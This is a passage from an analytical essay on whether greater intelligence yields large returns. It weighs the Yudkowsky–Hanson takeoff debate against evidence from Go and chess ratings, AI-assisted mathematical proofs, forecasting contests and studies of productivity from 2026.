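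His boldest claim about data comes from *That Alien Message*, a story he posted in 2008. A future humanity, with an average IQ of 140, receives pictures from another universe, one every ten years, each containing about four million bits. Physicists work out the geometry of the other universe from the first two or three pictures, and their descendants eventually outwit its inhabitants. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame.

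Yudkowsky claims only that general relativity would be one hypothesis among several. Three frames of an apple could not show whether Einstein or Newton was right. The people in the story also have an entire planet of researchers and ten years to study each picture, so their success owes as much to the amount and speed of their thinking as to its quality.

### AlphaGo Zero and Hanson's reply

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that had learned without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero* that it started with random moves and played against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, a search procedure used those estimates to look ahead, and the results improved the network. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40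 days, it had overtaken the version that beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of a long argument with Hanson. Hanson had stressed accumulated knowledge and a broad market of specialised components. AlphaGo Zero used neither, and it played better for ignoring centuries of human Go theory. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted such rapid progress and would have lost money betting against it. He granted that Go is a closed system that allows free practice, but noted that people had the same rules and still needed centuries to develop their theory.

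Much of that contrast is a difference in speed. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in three days, while a person playing two-hour games without sleep would need about 230 years to play one million. The result therefore shows more about how much a machine can practise in a short time than about how much it learns from each game, which would be closer to a measure of intelligence.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more of the many simple tools computer science had produced with superhuman performance at a particular task, such as sorting lists. He argued that systems that can do many different things have so far needed complicated combinations of tools, so success at one game is little evidence of how soon one AI could outperform the rest of the world across the economy.

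Language models, built on one fairly simple type of neural network, have since learned to write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions, which is more breadth than Hanson expected from simple tools. But they learned from an enormous amount of human writing and needed far more computing power than Yudkowsky had thought necessary. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the predictions in their debate, rates Hanson slightly better overall and clearly better on computing power. If AIs need huge numbers of chips to improve, reinvestment takes longer and an intelligence explosion within days becomes less likely.

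### Measuring the room above the best players

Chess and Go players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the formula predicts that the stronger player will score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the available points, with a draw worth half a point.

| Rating lead | Stronger player's score | Weaker player's points in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 |
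| 200 | 76% | 240 |
| 400 | 91% | 91 |
| 800 | 99% | 10 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1 |

A 400-point rating lead raises a player's expected score by 41 percentage points, and another 400 points raise it by only 8. Against people, a program seems to gain almost nothing from further improvement. Yet a program rated 800 points above the human champion would score 91% against one rated 400 points above. Whether the returns to skill level off therefore depends on whether a program is measured against people or against other programs.

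The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) reports ratings of about 3,400 for the best chess programs and about 2,800 for the champion Magnus Carlsen. By the formula, Carlsen would score about 3 points in 100 games against them. In Go, the article lists Ke Jie at about 3,700 and AlphaGo Zero at almost 5,200, which implies that he would win about one game in 5,600, a prediction nobody could check by playing. Ratings so far above the human range depend mostly on games between programs. Even a score of 100–0 does not determine the rating gap, since a player with an 800-point lead would win a hundred games in a row more than a third of the time.

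Handicaps make the gap easier to see. In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones. In January 2018, Ke Jie started with two extra stones against Fine Art, a program built by Tencent, and still lost. In chess, the stronger player can start without one of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an 18-game match in which the program played without one of its knights against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. It won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2, a score of 83%. The Elo formula would predict that score for a lead of about 280 points between players who start with equal pieces.

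Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimated what each handicap is worth at the start of a game, counting the loss of one particular pawn as 1. A knight was worth about 3, a rook 4 and a queen 8. By March 2026 the project was trying much larger handicaps in fast games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games against a program that gives up its queen for a knight, a handicap of about 5 on that scale. Offering the prize suggests that this handicap does not decide the result.

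These games reward skill at getting an opponent to make mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that, after giving up a piece, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping the position tense, and that the program often has to make its position even worse to create winning chances. Against perfect play, a side missing a knight loses however well it plays. The program recovers the material because people make mistakes under pressure. A scientist studying a chemical reaction has no opponent to pressure into mistakes.

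### How programs crossed the human range

More computing power helps a chess program less and less. As Yudkowsky noted, multiplying computing power by a given factor lets the program look a fixed number of moves further ahead, which seems to add a fixed number of rating points. If each doubling adds 50 points, a 400-point lead takes 256 times as much computing power and an 800-point lead takes about 65,000 times as much. A post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, also uses computer chess as an example of diminishing returns.

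Programs improved steadily anyway, because computing power grew exponentially. At fifty points every eighteen months, or about 33 a year, a program would take roughly half a century to cover the 1,600 points between a weak club player and the world champion. Chess programs took about that long to go from beating the worst players to beating the best, according to research by Katja Grace described in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). But most people only start paying attention when a machine can challenge grandmasters, and the last 200 points would take only about six years.

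Better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of play. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which was rated about 500 points higher and used a fifth of the computing power. If each doubling of computing power adds 50 points, the better software was worth about twelve doublings of hardware. Go programs improved even faster. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives a rating of 3,144 for the first AlphaGo to beat a professional and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, two years later. AlphaGo Zero also needed far fewer chips to play, although its training took a great deal of computing power.

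Progress can continue despite diminishing returns to one input if that input grows exponentially and algorithms improve. This counts against the fizzle scenario in games, but human engineers and chip makers produced the improvement. AlphaGo Zero and Deep Rybka did not use their playing skill to design better programs, so their ratings do not measure k.

### What a board game leaves out

A Go program is given the exact rules and can compute the result of any move without a real board. Practice takes only computing time, and every game ends with a clear winner. Biologists, by contrast, cannot simulate a whole human body accurately enough to replace a drug trial, and a real trial may take years and still give an ambiguous answer. Games therefore test the return to intelligence with almost all the usual bottlenecks removed. Superhuman play is strong evidence that human ability is not a natural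 ceiling, but it is only weak evidence about how much a better mind could do when it has to wait for experiments.

Go and chess may also leave unusually large room to improve on the best human players. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think chess is exceptional in this way. In a task where chance decides much of the outcome, or where experts are already near the best possible result, a far more intelligent machine could do barely better than people.

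Superhuman strength also does not extend to every position. Go programs far above human level have lost to amateurs who used unusual strategies. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* points out that the chess engine Stockfish fails in some positions that beginners understand.

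## Mathematics, forecasting and economic output in 2026

Machines had a lot of room to surpass the best people at chess and Go. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, argued in March 2026 that they have much less room to do so in intelligence itself. In posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio", meaning how efficiently a mind turns information into skill or understanding. Such a ratio has a best possible value. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further polishing changes little once the ball is almost a perfect sphere. He thinks smart people are close to that point, though not quite there. Machines will have more speed and memory, but he counts these as separate advantages, which people can mostly get from outside tools.

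A bent coin is a simple example of such a limit. Someone who watches 100 tosses can estimate the coin's chance of landing heads to within about five percentage points, and even a genius could do no better with the same tosses.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines beat people at chess mainly because people calculate slowly, and that speed matters little in most work. They expect many other tasks to have a high irreducible error, which is the error that remains in even the best possible prediction because chance partly decides the outcome. They think trained people already come close to that limit, so they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

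### The Riemann hypothesis

Jones's model predicts enormous gains in pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, and progress there was very fast in 2026. In June the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems (Howlett 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). By late November, AI had helped prove the most famous conjecture in the subject.

Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a conjecture, now called the Riemann hypothesis, that tightly limits the formula's error. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Instead of an ordinary paper, he wrote 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib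 communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

Mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture for 167 years, so it seems to be a problem where extra ability makes no difference until it reaches some threshold. But the proof also took an enormous amount of work. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it is probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written. One person finishing a hundred lines a day would need more than 450 years to write it.

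Alpöge's own contribution makes it harder to judge how much Claude contributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began the search in a simpler setting and later steered it towards one in which he might combine two ideas, and he says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this, because they compare AI with people who have AI to help them, as Alpöge did.

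OpenAI's work that autumn relied less on human guidance. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the company released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Speed and the use of many copies at once explain much of that number. But a person who writes one prompt supplies little of the reasoning, so most of the ideas must have come from the machine.

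### A limit that people had not reached

One of OpenAI's results concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns in the obvious way takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81 operations, and later work lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI-generated proofs lowered it to less than 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. Several mathematicians soon found proofs of their own, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains OpenAI's method.

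For tables with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 3 means a trillion operations, 2.371 means about three billion and 9/4 means one billion. Many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2, which would have meant 100 million. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better than 9/4. If a faster algorithm existed, someone could use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually fall below the minimum size set by a separate theorem, so no faster algorithm can exist.

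Matrix multiplication now fits Chollet's picture exactly, since no mind, however intelligent, can lower the exponent further. It did not fit before September. Progress had almost stopped near 2.37 because people were missing an idea, though an observer might reasonably have concluded that they had reached the limit. A plateau in human performance is therefore weak evidence that nothing better is possible.

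Chollet could answer that the machine succeeded through speed and memory, and that its conversion ratio was no better than a good mathematician's. The results don't rule that out. But he expects outside tools to make up the difference, and here they did not, even though mathematicians had computers throughout those decades.

Maier points out that neither theorem will speed up practical computing, because the exponent only describes how the number of operations grows as the tables become very large. AI achieved a great deal here in proving theorems but produced very little that people can use.

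### Forecasting and irreducible error

In forecasting, nobody can prove where the limit lies, but it is easy to write down what it would mean. Suppose that an event has a chance *p* of happening, given everything anyone could know today, and that a forecaster puts the chance at *q*. A common way to score the forecast is to count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and square the difference between that number and *q*. On average the error is

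p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability q, the forecaster's expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Better judgment can reduce only the second term. If the true chance is 70%, a perfect forecaster has an average error of 0.21 and someone who says 60% has one of 0.22, so even a much more intelligent forecaster would score only slightly better on such a question.

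The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that gather news and ask language models for probabilities. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus uses a different scoring rule from the one above, but it also has an irreducible part. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question in each contest, where a negative number means that the professionals did better:

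| Contest | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction when the professionals were far ahead, and it still holds on this measure, but only barely. The best individuals were still human in the summer, when four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

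AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). De Neufville had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but by August he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

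*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats their forecasting prediction as already refuted or soon to be. The Cup is weaker evidence for this than it seems. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd in the spring Cup, both among all 1,130 people and among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone who finished above it was among those 54. Answering most of the questions seems to matter a great deal, and a bot can do that without getting tired. The prediction was also about trained people, particularly in teams, and the teams tied.

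### What a tie means

The tie has two possible explanations, and a result from a single point in time can't distinguish between them. Both teams may have reached the limit, so that (q − p)² is close to zero for each. Or both may still make sizeable errors, and the bots may be about to overtake the professionals.

In the spring contest, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins. If both teams had made the best possible forecasts from the same information, their forecasts would have been identical. At least one team could therefore have done better, either by judging the evidence better or by finding more of it. The results don't show how much better its forecasts could have been, and the difference may be small.

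Forecasting results are harder to interpret. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction. *The copier line* then compared 527 forecasters on that benchmark with market prices they had been shown, and found that 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. Market prices may already reflect nearly everything anyone could know. Or people and machines may both have stayed close to the price, which would make them look equally good regardless of how good their own judgment was.

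Later contests could show which explanation is right. If there is a shared ceiling, the bots' score should stay near zero as the underlying models improve, and new bots should stop beating old ones on the same questions. If the machines are still improving, their score should become positive and keep rising. Small leads will be hard to detect, because the spring contest's 99 questions gave a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, and reducing that to one point would take roughly 1,300 questions. Metaculus could also average the two teams' forecasts, and if the average clearly beat both teams, that would show that neither had reached the limit.

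In the summer contest, adding hundreds of weaker bots to a team of the ten best made its forecasts much worse. The ten best bots almost matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below them.

### Software, laboratories and AI research

In ordinary work, it is harder to tell whether gains come from machines being smarter, faster or more numerous. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

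A bottleneck could easily produce this gap. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, 36 of them spent on coding. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to 13 and the release takes 77 hours, so the team can make 30% more releases in the same time. These hours are invented, but they show that the gap can arise without any decline in code quality. The gain seems to be mostly in speed and quantity, since the study measured how much code people produced. Smarter machines might produce better programs, which would probably attract more downloads, but the study found no matching rise in downloads.

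Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing.

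The hours saved are a gain in speed, and the growing backlog suggests a gain in the number of ideas, but it is weak evidence that the ideas are better. A much smarter assistant might shorten the backlog by showing which hypotheses are not worth testing, and perhaps that happened to some of the scientists whose backlogs shrank. The survey cannot show whether it did, because it did not measure how many of the hypotheses were true or important.

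In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI that helped with the research. If so, this cognitive reinvestment has had a substantial effect so far.

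METR's estimate does not separate the effect of better research ideas from the effects of faster programming or of many copies working at once. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A doubled pace also does not show that Yudkowsky's k is above 1, since a pace that doubles once and then stays constant is compatible with a lower k.

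### Smith's case for large gains without much smarter minds

Smith accepts that Chollet may be right. In his 2026 essay he writes that machines are now smarter than people, yet daily life has barely changed and productivity growth has been decent but not amazing. He thinks individual intelligence may be close to levelling off, at least in the kinds of thinking people do best. He still expects AI to raise productivity greatly, for reasons that don't depend on machines becoming much smarter than a person.

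The simplest is copying. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, but a society can build more data centres and robots by reinvesting part of what it produces. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture land in any city. The gain comes purely from quantity, so Cowen, who thinks numbers matter little, would presumably expect less from it.

Smith also expects AI to help with knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines so smooth that, if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No single employee could explain how to make them, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread among many people. Smith suggests that a factory could record its workers and machines with sensors, and that AI could use the recordings to propose small changes to the process. This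 would take speed and the ability to handle a lot of data. But the factory would still have to try each change, and Smith expects many to fail, so the time needed to run the machinery could become the next bottleneck.

Smith's most ambitious suggestion is that some parts of nature follow "cloud laws", regularities that are not chaotic but are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human communication with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone extracting such rules. Smith wonders whether economies, turbulent air or plasma might be similar. AlphaFold's protein predictions would also fit the idea, but it remains a guess in most of the fields he names.

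Smith attributes this last advantage to a computer's memory, not its intelligence. Chollet makes the same distinction, but psychologists often include working memory in tests of intelligence. Many people would call a mind smarter if it could consider a million facts at once and so find a law that no person could. On that definition, Smith's cloud laws would show very high returns to intelligence. Part of his agreement with Chollet therefore depends on what each of them excludes from intelligence.

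AI's weak effect on the economy so far does not settle whether the returns to intelligence are large, because adoption has only begun. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to change the economy. An early estimate in Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, put generative AI's share of American working hours at 0.5 to 3.5%. Even if AI doubled what people produced in 3.5% of their hours, total output would rise by only 3.5%. Usage has grown since then, but one would still expect small effects on national output this early, whether the returns to intelligence are high or low. Small effects would be much better evidence for Cowen's estimate of half a percentage point if they persisted after most firms had reorganised their work around AI.
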